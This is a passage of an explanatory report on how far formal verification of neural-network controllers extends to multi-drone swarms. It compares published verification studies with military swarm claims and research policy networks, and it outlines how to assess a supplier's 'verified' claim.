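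The model also approximates the effect of the drones outside each pair. With seven drones, there are five others, which the model replaces with random processes estimated from another 1,000 simulated episodes. Farooq and Iqbal state that they do not claim provably conservative bounds. They estimate that errors in these processes could add up to 1.68 percentage points over 21 pairs in the worst case. They write that this leaves the total well below 1%, but adding it to the computed 0.41% gives 2.09%. The worst case is very pessimistic, and simulations of seven drones gave 0.38%, close to the computed figure. Even so, the calculation doesn't rule out a collision probability above the threshold.

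Assume-guarantee reasoning is a sounder way to account for the other drones. The analyst proves a property of one component under an assumption about the rest of the system, then proves that the rest of the system satisfies the assumption. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes this for systems that contain neural networks, and identifies finding suitable assumptions as the main difficulty. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that future work could assume a drone within a distance of 3 sends an "avoid" message with a probability of at least 0.9. Their seven-drone result doesn't use any such assumption.

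The discrete model makes 200 steps feasible. Every position is one of 400 cells, movement is deterministic, and messages come from a fixed list. Farooq and Iqbal also tried two policies with continuous messages, but they had to group the messages into 128 clusters before PRISM could handle them. For five drones, the analysis then took about three hours instead of 52 minutes, and the trees copied the networks less accurately. They estimate that a model based on continuous motion could have 10 to 100 times as many states.

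On the grid, two drones collide only if they occupy the same cell, so swapping neighbouring cells does not count as a collision. The drones start in random cells, and Farooq and Iqbal say the results do not cover other starting arrangements, such as drones that begin close together.

The largest test used seven drones. Going beyond seven or eight would require grouping the drones in a hierarchy, according to the paper. Its ten-drone example assumes a collision probability of 0.03% for each of the 45 pairs. These add up to 1.35%, which would exceed the threshold even if every pair were safe enough by itself.

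### Four agents with recurrent networks

Hosseini and colleagues analyse the networks themselves and all the agents together, so their results don't depend on a substitute for the policy or a statistical model of the neighbours. The networks are recurrent, so each has a memory that it updates at every step. This suits agents that can't observe everything at once, but the analysis must track these memories as well as the agents' positions. A network with two recurrent layers of 8 neurons has 16 memory values, so four agents have 64.

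The method first propagates bounds on the states and memories from one step to the next, which is fast but over-approximates. If these bounds can't settle the property, the method encodes all the agents and steps as one mixed-integer program, with the same kind of 0-or-1 variables as Dong and colleagues' analysis. The bounds reduce the number of these variables, because only the neurons they leave undecided need one. The program is exact for vehicles whose motion is piecewise linear. For other vehicles, Hosseini and colleagues approximate the motion with linear pieces, so the proof applies to the approximation.

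Their test with several agents uses Simple Spread, a standard exercise in which two or four agents move in a plane and try to cover the same number of landmarks without colliding. Each agent sees the positions of all the agents and landmarks. Hosseini and colleagues did not check whether the agents collide. They checked two properties of the first agent's position, with a time bound t of up to 9:

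- the agent reaches a landmark within t steps and stays at one for t more;
- at any time in the first t steps, the agent will be at a landmark within the next t.

At t = 9, both properties cover up to 18 steps. Four agents then require up to 1,152 neuron evaluations, each of which could need a 0-or-1 variable. The method settled both properties, but computing time grew almost exponentially with t.

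The paper reports that one property holds and the other fails, but the printed formulas make this impossible. Under the formula for the property that holds, the agent reaches a landmark and stays there. Under the formula for the one that fails, the agent keeps returning to a landmark, which is also true of any agent that stays at one. The text describes the two properties in the opposite order from the formulas, so the labels were probably swapped. If so, the method proved that the first agent keeps returning to a landmark and refuted the claim that it reaches one and stays.

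According to Hosseini and colleagues, Akintunde and others had already published a method for this kind of joint analysis in 2020. It handles several agents with feedforward networks, which have no memory, and checks properties with a time limit. An earlier method from the same group handles recurrent networks but only one agent. It unrolls the network into a feedforward one that gets larger with each step.

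Hosseini and colleagues compared their method with this earlier one on a simulated single-agent lunar lander whose network had two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. For the tightest limit on the lander's angle, the earlier method took 23 seconds for one step and 8,649 seconds for five, and exceeded the 10,000-second time limit at six. The newer method took 50 seconds for five steps and 396 for ten. Better algorithms have therefore extended the horizon, but only from five steps to at least ten.

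They also proved that one network keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely, by finding a set of states that the system never leaves. For the tests with four agents, they report only properties with a time limit.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid much of this computation by estimating how often a recurrent network chooses an undesired action. For a given observation, they sample the memories the network could have at that point. They do this for each agent separately and report the estimate for the worst agent. This estimate is statistical and covers one decision, so it doesn't show what happens when several vehicles affect each other over time.

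### Fifty vehicles, but only one network

Jafarpour and colleagues analysed platoons of 1 to 50 vehicles moving in a plane. The leader uses a neural network with two layers of 100 neurons, trained to guide it to a target while avoiding a circular obstacle. Each follower sets its acceleration with a fixed formula based on its distance and speed relative to the vehicle ahead. With 50 vehicles, the system has 200 state variables but only one neural-controlled agent.

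Their tool, ReachMM, encloses the states in a box by following a single trajectory of a larger system, as immrax does. It bounds the leader's network once per integration step, however many vehicles follow. They tested an "interconnection" version, which bounds the network's output and inserts the result into the equations of motion, and an "interaction" version, which also tracks how the output changes with the state. The interaction version gave tighter boxes for the platoon.

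Jafarpour and colleagues ran POLAR and JuliaReach on the same platoons for comparison. The table gives computing times in seconds for 1.5 seconds of driving.

| Vehicles | State variables | ReachMM, interconnection | ReachMM, interaction | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 14 | 13 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 43 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 316 | Failed |
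| 50 | 200 | 2.4 | 46 | 4,256 | Failed |

JuliaReach either reached its maximum number of steps or ran out of time on the two largest platoons with every setting Jafarpour and colleagues tried. POLAR finished, but took about 13 times as long for 50 vehicles as for 20. Both tools ran a slightly easier problem than ReachMM, without small disturbances or the limit on acceleration.

POLAR handled a platoon of 50 vehicles, which has far more state variables than the 12 in the competition's largest problems. But the platoon is easy in other ways. Each position starts in a range only 0.05 wide, and each velocity has an exact starting value. No vehicle affects the ones ahead of it, so the 49 followers don't change the leader's reachable set. Adding vehicles tests how well a tool handles more variables, but not more networks.

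ReachMM's faster version took 0.3 seconds for the leader alone, so 50 vehicles with networks of the same size might take around 15 seconds if each network needed only a few inputs. The obstacle would probably be precision rather than computing time, because boxes discard the relations between vehicles and every additional network would add its own error.

Jafarpour and colleagues used ReachMM on single networks for adaptive cruise control, spacecraft docking and one of the cart-on-a-spring problems from the 2022 competition. It couldn't verify the other problems in that competition, which they attribute to long horizons and the build-up of over-approximation. For the platoons, they report computing times and plot the reachable sets for nine vehicles, but they don't state whether every vehicle avoids the obstacle.

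### What the studies gave up to include more agents

In the papers that give two or more agents neural networks and report the networks' size, no agent has more than 40 hidden neurons, while the competition's quadrotor has 192. These studies cover 1 to 18 control steps, compared with 50 in the quadrotor proof. Their vehicle models are also simpler, with linear or piecewise linear motion, and none includes the angles and rotation rates that make up half of the quadrotor's 12 state variables.

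The studies with larger networks or longer horizons simplified other parts of the problem. Farooq and Iqbal reached 200 steps with seven drones by removing the networks from the model and restricting positions to a grid. Jafarpour and colleagues used a 200-neuron network, but in only one vehicle.

The studies' methods and problems differ too much to show how many agents an analyst would have to give up for a larger network or a longer flight. Measurements within a single study are more reliable. Computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of vehicles for Gates and colleagues' decomposed platoon, and almost exponentially with the number of steps in Hosseini and colleagues' joint analysis. So when an analyst can treat agents separately or in pairs, adding agents may take less extra computation than extending the horizon. This may not hold for a swarm in which each drone reacts to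 many others, since neither of the studies that analysed seven or more networks or trees over several steps produced a sound safety proof.

Dong and colleagues stopped at ten agents, Gates and colleagues at nine, and Hosseini and colleagues at four. None of them reports that a larger case failed, so these counts may not be the most their methods can handle. The clearest failure as vehicles were added was with JuliaReach, which failed somewhere between 9 and 20 vehicles, only one of which had a neural network.

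A developer could exceed one of these counts and still not have a proof for a realistic swarm. The published results include ten agents, 192-neuron networks and 50 control steps, but no study listed here with several neural-controlled agents has more than one of the three.

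## Swarm sizes and policy networks proposed for military use

Military announcements mention many more vehicles than the verification studies cover. Chinese state television reports one operator controlling more than 200 drones, and the United States plans to buy 340,000 attack drones by early 2028. But reports from the war in Ukraine mostly describe groups of three to eight drones that divide a task among themselves. Developers seldom disclose which neural networks these systems use, so published research is the best available guide to the networks' type and size.

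A headline figure may be the number of drones bought, launched, supervised by one person or coordinating with each other. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) distinguishes a swarm from a large salvo. A hundred drones launched together on pre-programmed routes are a salvo, while drones in a swarm exchange information, redistribute targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. The difference matters for verification because an analyst can treat the drones in a salvo one at a time.

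The table lists the main figures, newest first. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Date | Programme | Headline figure | What the figure is | Craft per operator | Craft reported to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | US deliveries to Central Command | Over 1,300 | Quantity delivered | – | – |
| July 2026 | Russian Geran-2 groups | 20 to 30 | Claimed combat use | – | 20 to 30, claimed |
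| June 2026 | Legion, US Navy | "Dozens" | Demonstration | "Dozens" claimed, seven platforms listed | – |
| May 2026 | Project Flytrap, US Army | "Tens" | Exercise | – | – |
| February 2026 | Drone Dominance, US | 340,000 | Purchase target | More than one, in later phases only | – |
| January 2026 | Nemyx, US live-fire test | 3 | Demonstration | 3 | 3 |
| January 2026 | Chinese defence university | Over 200 | Claimed test result | Over 200, claimed | – |
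| September 2025 | Swarmer, Ukraine | 25 | Test | 3 to 8 in combat | 3 to 8 in combat |
| 2023 | Replicator, US | Thousands | Target for August 2025, missed | – | – |
| 2017 to 2021 | OFFSET, US | 250 | Research target | 130 real and 30 simulated | – |

### United States

The 340,000 figure comes from the Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion purchase in four phases. According to Swarm Defense (2026), one of 25 companies the Pentagon picked to compete in the first phase, that phase tests drones individually. Only the third and fourth phases require one operator to control several at once. SlashGear's *30,000 New Drones* reports that the first order was for 30,000 drones. Those drones therefore need not coordinate at all, and the requirement for later models is only "more than one" per operator.

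Swarm Defense says its software lets one person control thousands of drones without collisions. As evidence, it cites eight years of drone shows in which the software adjusts flight paths in real time to keep the drones apart. This coordination is limited, since a drone in a show doesn't have to find a target, cope with jamming or take over a crashed drone's task. The company describes a path deconfliction algorithm, which sounds more like hand-written rules than a learned policy.

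The newest American figure is even less informative about swarms. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that the Pentagon delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to US Central Command this year, but all of them might be flown individually.

Replicator, which began in 2023, was meant to deliver thousands of coordinated air, land and sea systems by August 2025. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the programme fell short and that in exercises the software frequently failed to identify targets or coordinate fleets of vehicles.

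The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over Replicator's work in 2025. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced that a new task force under US Special Operations Command would absorb the group, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. The Pentagon has outlined nearly $55 billion for this work, but Congress has not approved it. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes a planned command that would spread autonomous systems across the armed forces. Swarm sizes cannot be calculated from these funding and organisational plans.

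Work on coordination itself includes the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a competition with up to $100 million in awards. DIU (2026), the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, wants software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch input into tasks for a whole fleet. Its announcement doesn't specify a number of vehicles. By November the entries had gone through live testing, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* says that the Pentagon will publish results once the competition ends. A large number of vehicles in those results would not necessarily mean that the vehicles react to one another, because an orchestrator can give each one a separate task.

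In a live-fire test at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 13 January 2026, one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets, Janes reports, citing the software company Auterion. Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026) explains that the company's Nemyx software runs on each drone, and that the drones communicate and organise the attack according to set priorities. If they lose contact with the operator, each one continues its task.

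The numbers reported for two other demonstrations are larger but vaguer. After a US Navy exercise in June 2026, the head of Swarm Aero (2026) spoke of one operator directing "dozens" of air and sea craft with the company's Legion software. The company's list of results mentions seven unique platforms and dozens of sensors, but "platforms" could mean individual vehicles or types of vehicle, so the true count is unclear. Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026) reports that soldiers in Project Flytrap, an exercise in Lithuania, sometimes massed "tens of drones at a time" to test their systems and pin down opposing troops. Many pilots flying one drone each could do the same.

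The older OFFSET programme, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran from 2017 to 2021, had a clearer target of up to 250 small air and ground robots supporting infantry in a city for up to six hours. In one field experiment by a team led by Raytheon BBN, a single operator controlled 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones. The operator chose from a library of tactics, such as surrounding a building, and the software assigned vehicles to carry them out. The vehicles' behaviour was mostly scripted, and far fewer than 130 may have had to react to one another at any moment.

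### China

In January 2026 Chinese state television reported tests at the Chinese military's National University of Defence Technology. It claimed that one person can control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched simultaneously from several vehicles, according to NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator*. Some drones scout, others jam or act as decoys, and others attack. A researcher at the university said that each drone has its own algorithm and that the drones agree on their roles by "autonomous negotiation".

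Each launch vehicle of the Swarm I system carries up to 48 drones, according to Il Giornale's *200 droni, 1 soldato*, so 200 drones would need at least five vehicles. The claim is that one operator controls all 200, but it doesn't specify how many drones negotiate with each other. All of them might, or they might work in groups of a few dozen that search separate areas, and these would be very different systems to verify. There is no independent account of the test.

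Some coverage reports the claim alongside a much smaller experiment. Ekonomim's *Çin'den otonom dron sürüsü gösterisi* describes a simulation at Beihang University in which five defending drones disabled five attackers in 5.3 seconds. The simulation comes from a different institution and involves only ten drones, so it can't support the figure of 200.

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company, is more cautious than the television report. It wrote in September 2026 that "hundreds of drones flying together" can look impressive without being effective in combat. Liang (2026) reports in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* that CETC considers formation changes, path planning and task allocation solved for large groups of fixed-wing drones. CETC says that developers are still exploring how swarms can adapt their tactics against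 an opponent, and that swarms mixing different types of craft are not yet mature.

### Ukraine

The best evidence of combat use comes from Ukraine, but its figures need the most qualification. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Both work for Swarmer, and some of the missions counted may have involved a single drone.

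Most Ukrainian swarm missions use three drones, other units have flown as many as eight, and tests have reached 25, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. Firstpost adds that Swarmer was preparing trials with more than 100. Both relay a Wall Street Journal account from September 2025. In August 2026, Militarnyi still described combat deployments as tactical and mentioned groups of three, eight or "even twenty-five".

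The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes a group of three drones in which one finds the target and two bomb it. One operator controls all three, but the crew also includes a planner and a navigator, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). That is one crew member per drone, whereas a conventional setup would need nine people.

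The drones make some decisions jointly. The scout plots a route, and the bombers determine when to release their munitions. Swarmer's US chief executive told AFP that people choose the targets and that pilots take over for the attack in some missions, according to The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*. In the same article, the head of Ukraine's Defense AI Center says drone swarms are "in the testing phase", and the deputy commander-in-chief says existing projects are not large-scale.

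The newest Ukrainian system coordinates its drones less. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026) describes how frontline units deliver cargo with groups of drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system computes collision-free routes for the whole group, so the drones may not need to react to one another in flight. They take off one after another, and for the last few minutes the operator flies each one manually, switching between them with a click.

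Operation Spiderweb used 117 drones against Russian air bases in June 2025, but Militarnyi notes that they did not act as a collective, so the operation was not a swarm of 117. Its success came from planning and from positioning the drones close to their targets.

### Russia, Israel and Britain

TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* quotes a Russian defence ministry journal, which claims that Russia used "autonomous swarm groups" of 20 to 30 Geran-2 attack drones in combat in February 2026. According to the journal, algorithms assigned some drones to reconnaissance, some to act as decoys and others to strike. TASS and the journal both belong to the Russian state, and Militarnyi reports that individual drones of this type generally follow assigned routes. Militarnyi finds no public evidence of hundreds of them redistributing targets in flight,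 which is reason to treat the claim with caution, although it doesn't rule out smaller cooperating groups.

The V2U, another Russian drone, uses a simple swarm rule. According to The Straits Times, each drone has wings of a different colour, which sets its place in the queue of targets. If the second drone detects that the first has missed, it attacks the same target. If it loses sight of the drone ahead, it may jump the queue and take the following drones with it. Britain's Brimstone missile, in service for more than 20 years, also assigns successive missiles to successive targets. Both systems may use machine learning to recognise drones or targets, but their coordination rules are scripted.

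The drones Israel used in Gaza in 2021 are often called the first combat swarm. They tracked down groups that were firing rockets, but it is unclear how the drones communicated with one another.

### What is known about the networks in military swarms

A swarm can use artificial intelligence without having any neural-controlled agents. Its neural networks might only recognise objects in camera images, while a conventional program chooses a route and a conventional autopilot steers. Fink and Westlake, for example, mention verified datasets as a way to improve object recognition.

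The hardware Auterion used at Camp Blanding would allow such a division. Its Skynode unit combines a flight controller with a separate mission computer. Swarm software on the mission computer could choose a target while the flight controller computes the motor commands. Public descriptions of Nemyx mention priorities and communication between drones, but that isn't enough to tell whether a neural network makes any of the decisions.

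The Chinese descriptions are the clearest evidence of learning. CETC says that swarms have moved from fixed programming to "adaptive optimization" through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. State television also mentions extensive training in simulators and real flights. But neither CETC nor state television gives the number of layers or neurons, or says whether the learned part steers the aircraft or only divides up tasks. A swarm of 200 drones could therefore count as 200 neural-controlled agents or as none under the definition used for the verification results.

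### Published policies as a substitute

The networks below are research systems, and there is no evidence that any military uses them. They are typical of learned swarm policies whose developers have published the details.

The simplest network controls one drone. Molchanov, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real*, trained a policy in simulation and flew it on several types of quadrotor. "Multi" refers to those types, not to a swarm. The network takes 18 numbers describing the drone's position relative to its goal, velocity, orientation and rotation, and passes them through two layers of 64 neurons. Its four outputs set the thrust of the rotors. It has 5,636 parameters (weights and constants).

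Defence laboratories have studied learned coordination mainly in simulation. *Multi-Agent Coordination Profiles through State Space Perturbations* (Asher et al., 2019), from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes simulated pursuers trained to chase prey together. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) introduced a widely used method for such tasks. During training, a second network, the critic, scores each agent's actions using information about all agents. After training, each agent runs only its own policy, a feedforward network with two layers of 64 neurons, so an analysis of the finished swarm can ignore the critic.

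In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) moved from controlling one drone to controlling a swarm. Each drone runs the same policy, which also receives the relative positions and velocities of nearby drones. That adds six inputs per neighbour, so a drone with six neighbours has 54 inputs. They compared a plain feedforward network with one that averages the information from all neighbours and one that uses attention to weight neighbours by importance. They then flew learned policies on real quadrotors, which held their positions and swapped places.

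*Collision Avoidance and Navigation for a Quadrotor Swarm Using End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhehui Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) added obstacles and used attention for both obstacles and neighbouring drones. Its policy controlled 32 drones in simulation and eight in the real world.

Two other designs replace the list of nearby drones with different information. *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks* (Tolstaya, Gama and colleagues, 2019) has robots pass information along a chain of neighbours. Its network learned to imitate a central controller that sees the whole flock. The Army Research Laboratory helped fund the work. *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives each drone a depth image, which records the distance to whatever is in front of it. These drones avoid one another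 without communicating.

| Work | Network | Main inputs | Agents in training | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molchanov and colleagues | Feedforward, 2 × 64 | Own motion | 1 | One real quadrotor at a time |
| Lowe and colleagues | Feedforward, 2 × 64 | Own motion and other agents' positions | A few | A few simulated agents |
| Batra and colleagues | Feedforward, averaging or attention | Own motion and nearby drones | 8 | Real quadrotors in small groups |
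| Zhehui Huang and colleagues | Attention | Own motion, nearby drones and obstacles | 8 | 32 simulated, 8 real |
| Tolstaya and colleagues | Graph layers | Motion of neighbours, relayed over several links | About 100 | About 100 simulated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Image layers and memory | Depth image of 16 × 12 pixels | – | Several real drones |

Policies flown on real swarms can be small. Batra et al. and Zhehui Huang et al. used the Crazyflie, a quadrotor that weighs about 27 grams and has one megabyte of program storage. That is enough for about 260,000 four-byte parameters, before subtracting the space for the drone's other software. A military drone with a mission computer could run a network many times larger, especially if it processes video.

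### How these networks differ from the benchmark networks

The competition uses plain feedforward networks with weights that stay fixed after training. Attention, graph layers, memory and image inputs each change what a verification tool has to compute.

**Attention** computes some of its weights from the current inputs, so a tool has to bound products of two uncertain quantities instead of an uncertain quantity and a known number. For example, if a policy gives two neighbours scores of 0 and 1, the usual formula turns these into weights of 0.27 and 0.73. If each score could be anywhere between 0 and 1, each weight could be anywhere between 0.27 and 0.73, and the information it multiplies is uncertain too.

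Graph layers connect each robot to those within range, so its neighbours can change, and its action can depend on robots several links away.

**Memory** adds state variables for a tool to track, as in Hosseini and colleagues' recurrent networks.

**Camera images** depend on the surroundings as well as the vehicle's state, so a closed-loop proof also needs a mathematical model of what the camera sees from every possible position. Even the tiny images that Zhang and colleagues use have 192 pixels, and an ordinary 640 × 480 image has 307,200.

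One of Batra and colleagues' designs averages the neighbours' information, which is easier for verification tools to handle. When the number of neighbours is fixed, an average is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so this design remains close to a plain feedforward network.

### Mission durations and control rates

Published flight and mission times range from minutes to hours. According to Il Giornale, the drones of China's Swarm II system can fly for more than 60 minutes and have a range of about 150 kilometres. OFFSET's six-hour target applied to the whole mission, and small drones would have to land for battery changes during it. A Crazyflie can fly for about seven minutes.

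Military sources rarely give control rates, and the rate depends on what the network outputs. A network that only assigns tasks might run once a second, completing 3,600 control steps an hour. One that sends velocity commands ten times a second would complete 36,000 an hour. A policy that sets rotor thrusts directly has to run much faster. The Crazyflie's standard software, for example, updates its attitude control 500 times a second, and a policy running at that rate would complete 210,000 control steps in a seven-minute flight.

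## Judging whether a proposed swarm lies within the demonstrated limits

Anyone who wants to check a claim that a swarm is "verified" can compare it with the published proofs in five steps:

1. Write the proposed swarm in the eight figures used for closed-loop results.
2. State the exact property, including which craft must stay apart, by how much and for how long.
3. Compare each figure with the nearest published proof, using one proof at a time.
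4. List the simplifications that would close each gap.
5. Write down the assumption that each simplification adds.

The second step requires care because the ARCH organisers still distribute their properties as plain text, which Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard format could specify more clearly. In their report, the quadrotor's altitude must reach a target range and stay there within a five-second horizon, but no deadline is given for reaching it. In the attitude control problem, the body is unsafe only if six variables are all within specified ranges at once, so proving that one variable stays outside its range is enough to prove safety. A reader who mistook these ranges for six separate safety limits would think the result much stronger than it is.

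### Fifty quadrotors for ten minutes

Suppose a supplier claims to have verified that 50 quadrotors using a learned policy will not come within one metre of each other for ten minutes. Each drone has 12 state variables, and its network runs ten times a second. Assume also that each network and each drone's initial set are the same size as in the competition.

The table compares this hypothetical swarm with the competition quadrotor and with the nine-vehicle platoon that Gates and colleagues analysed.

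| Figure | Proposed swarm | Competition quadrotor | Nine-vehicle platoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 50 | 1 | 9 |
| Neural-controlled agents | 50 | 1 | 9 |
| State dimensions | 600 | 12 | 27 |
| Hidden neurons | 9,600 (192 per drone) | 192 | 270 (30 per vehicle) |
| Control steps | 6,000 (10 minutes) | 50 (5 seconds) | 5 (half a second) |
| Width of the initial set | 0.8 in each position and velocity | 0.8 in each position and velocity | Distance error 0.2, velocity 0.1, acceleration 0.02 |
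| Computing time | For the supplier to state | 33 s with CORA | About 4 s per vehicle, measured for up to five |
| Verdict | "Verified", according to the supplier | Verified | Reachable sets only |

The swarm has 50 times as many agents, states and neurons as the quadrotor proof and 120 times as many control steps. Its networks therefore make 6,000 times as many neuron evaluations as those in the proof, or 57.6 million during the flight. The platoon is closer to the swarm than the quadrotor proof is in number of agents, but further from it in states per vehicle, network size and horizon.

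The properties also differ, since the quadrotor's concerns a single altitude and the swarm's concerns 1,225 distances, one for each pair of drones. Each distance is the square root of a sum of squares, like the speed and distance that make the docking problem hard. The supplier could avoid the square roots by proving the stronger property that every two drones are always at least a metre apart along one of the three axes.

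No published proof comes close to covering this claim, so the supplier would have to produce a new one. An assessor could ask for the model, the property, the initial set and the code, all of which the competition makes public for its own results. The supplier would probably have used simplifications like these:

| Gap | Simplification | What remains | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 states | Analyse the drones in pairs | 24 states | The result holds whatever the other 48 drones do |
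| 1,225 pairs | Let one pair stand for all | 1 pair | All drones are identical and respond only to relative positions and velocities |
| 12 states per drone | Leave angles and rotation rates to a conventional autopilot | 9 states per pair (relative position and both velocities) | The autopilot follows the network's commands within a known error |
| 6,000 control steps | Repeat a 50-step proof 120 times | 50 steps | Each period ends in a state from which the next can start |
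| Neighbours that change | Let each network respond only to the six nearest drones | A fixed number of inputs | Drones further away never matter, and sensors always find the nearest six |

Together these assumptions reduce the problem to two agents, nine states and 50 steps. A single competition quadrotor has more states than that, so an assessor can learn little from the size of the final calculation and has to judge the assumptions instead.

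Assuming that the drones are identical is reasonable at launch, but the assumption fails when one has a damaged propeller or a weak battery. Without that assumption, all 1,225 pairs need their own analysis. The earlier estimate for full quadrotors was 16,384 subsets of starting states per pair. At CROWN-Reach's average of 3.4 seconds per subset, analyzing five seconds of flight would take about 15 hours for one pair and more than two years for all of them.

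The assumption about the other 48 drones is probably the hardest to justify. If a policy receives six numbers for each neighbour, as in the swarm policies of Batra and colleagues, five neighbours outside the pair add 30 inputs to each network. When those inputs can take any value, the network may output almost any command, and the proof will fail. The analyst could assume instead that no third drone is within five metres, but would then have to prove that the swarm keeps this spacing. To avoid a circular argument, the analyst can use induction, assuming the spacing at one control step and proving for every pair that it still holds at the next.

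### Two craft for five seconds

A more modest claim is that two quadrotors, each with its own network, avoid each other for five seconds. This system has 24 states and 384 hidden neurons, and runs for 50 control steps. It has twice as many agents, states and neurons as the competition quadrotor, and the same horizon.

Published proofs cover parts of this claim separately. The quadrotor proof has the right vehicle model and duration. The adaptive cruise control proof covers two vehicles, a separation property and 50 control steps, but only one of the vehicles is neural-controlled. In Dong and colleagues' one-step proof, both agents have neural networks, but their motion is linear.

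An easier version would start from adaptive cruise control and give the lead car its own network. The system would still have six states and 50 control steps, but 200 neurons instead of 100. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verify the current version in 0.5 to 3.2 seconds, which leaves ample time for extra computation. For the cars to avoid each other, the lead car's network would also have to respond to the car behind. Errors could then pass in both directions, so a proof, though likely, is not certain.

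Two full quadrotors are a harder case. Even if analyzing a pair took ten times the estimated 15 hours, it would finish in under a week on the competition's server. Existing tools therefore seem capable of producing a proof for two quadrotors, provided that the networks respond only to relative positions, the initial set is narrow enough, and the model, like the competition's, leaves out wind and sensor error.

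If the craft start far enough apart, the problem is easier still, because an analyst can compute each one's reachable set separately, allowing for any position of the other, and check that the two sets never overlap.

### What the comparison can't settle

The tools' developers agreed on the competition problems, so the largest, with 12 states, does not mark the tools' limit. Sasaki and colleagues reused the problems in 2026 to track progress. POLAR has analysed a platoon with 200 state variables, although only one vehicle had a neural network. A swarm that exceeds the benchmark sizes may therefore be verifiable.

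Smaller systems are not always easier to verify, however. The docking problem has four states and remains unsolved. An assessor therefore needs a proof for the proposed system before accepting a claim about it, even if the system's figures are smaller than those of a published proof.

A short horizon may matter less than the table suggests, because a short proof can sometimes cover a long flight. Let X₀ be the set of initial states and X₅₀ the set computed after 50 control steps, or five seconds. If every set up to X₅₀ is safe and X₅₀ lies inside X₀, then every trajectory is back in X₀ after five seconds and the same proof applies again. One 50-step proof would then cover all 120 five-second periods of the ten-minute flight, and any longer flight.

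The competition's quadrotor proof doesn't meet this condition, because the drone has to climb to an altitude outside its starting range. Redefining altitude relative to the target wouldn't be enough, because all the angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero and would have to return to exactly zero. The developers would need an initial set with some width in all 12 variables and a proof that the drone returns to it.

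A tool could also compute a new proof during the flight, starting from the drone's measured state. The measurements would give a narrow initial set, but the tools are still too slow for this quadrotor. Even for its much smaller initial set, JuliaReach took 9.5 seconds on the competition's 64-core server to analyse five seconds of flight. The drone also needs a safe manoeuvre, verified in advance, in case the tool finishes too late or returns "unknown".

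Neither approach helps with events outside the model. The unicycle is the only one of the 12 problems with a disturbance in its equations of motion, an error of at most 0.0001 in its acceleration. JuliaReach treats this error as constant, so its proof doesn't cover a disturbance that changes during the run, as wind does. An analyst can include gusts, lost messages or missing drones by allowing wider ranges, but each addition enlarges the computed sets. An adversary can exceed any range the analyst chose. If a proof allows position errors of up to 0.1 metres and jamming causes an error of 50 metres, the proof no longer applies.

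### Whether other methods are enough

Results from people who build verification tools support the conclusion that nobody can currently verify a large learned swarm as one stacked system. Their warnings about high-dimensional systems, including those by Schilling and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues, are also the best support for the broader argument that the gap rules out formal assurance for learned swarms. But these warnings concern particular methods, and each group proposes a way around part of the problem.

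The opposing argument is that a swarm doesn't need a proof of that kind. One alternative is decomposition, which has the drawbacks described above. Three others avoid computing reachable sets for the whole mission.

Before a vehicle in flight carries out a command from its network, a runtime monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still avoid a collision afterwards. If it couldn't, the backup takes over. The proof then has to cover only the monitor and the backup, so the size of the learned network no longer matters. Phillips and colleagues' eight drones, which checked their boxes for overlap, show that drones can run such checks in flight. In guidance on developmental testing, the Department of Defense (2025) recommends runtime assurance, the general name for this approach, alongside simulation and adversarial testing.

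It is hard to find a backup that always works. A single drone might be able to stop and hover, but 50 drones flying close together might not have room to do so at once. The monitor also needs the other drones' positions. If it gets these from broadcasts, jamming disables the check when the drones are likely to need it.

Barrier certificates remove the time limit instead. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is at most zero throughout the initial set and positive throughout the unsafe set. If no control step can take the system from B ≤ 0 to B > 0, no trajectory from the initial set is in the unsafe set at any control step. One check replaces the analysis of 6,000 steps, though the motion between steps needs a similar condition. Someone still has to find a suitable B, and the check has to cover every state in which B is at most zero. Zhou, Wu and Yang, who use learned certificates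 for interconnected systems, are the clearest advocates of this approach for groups of agents.

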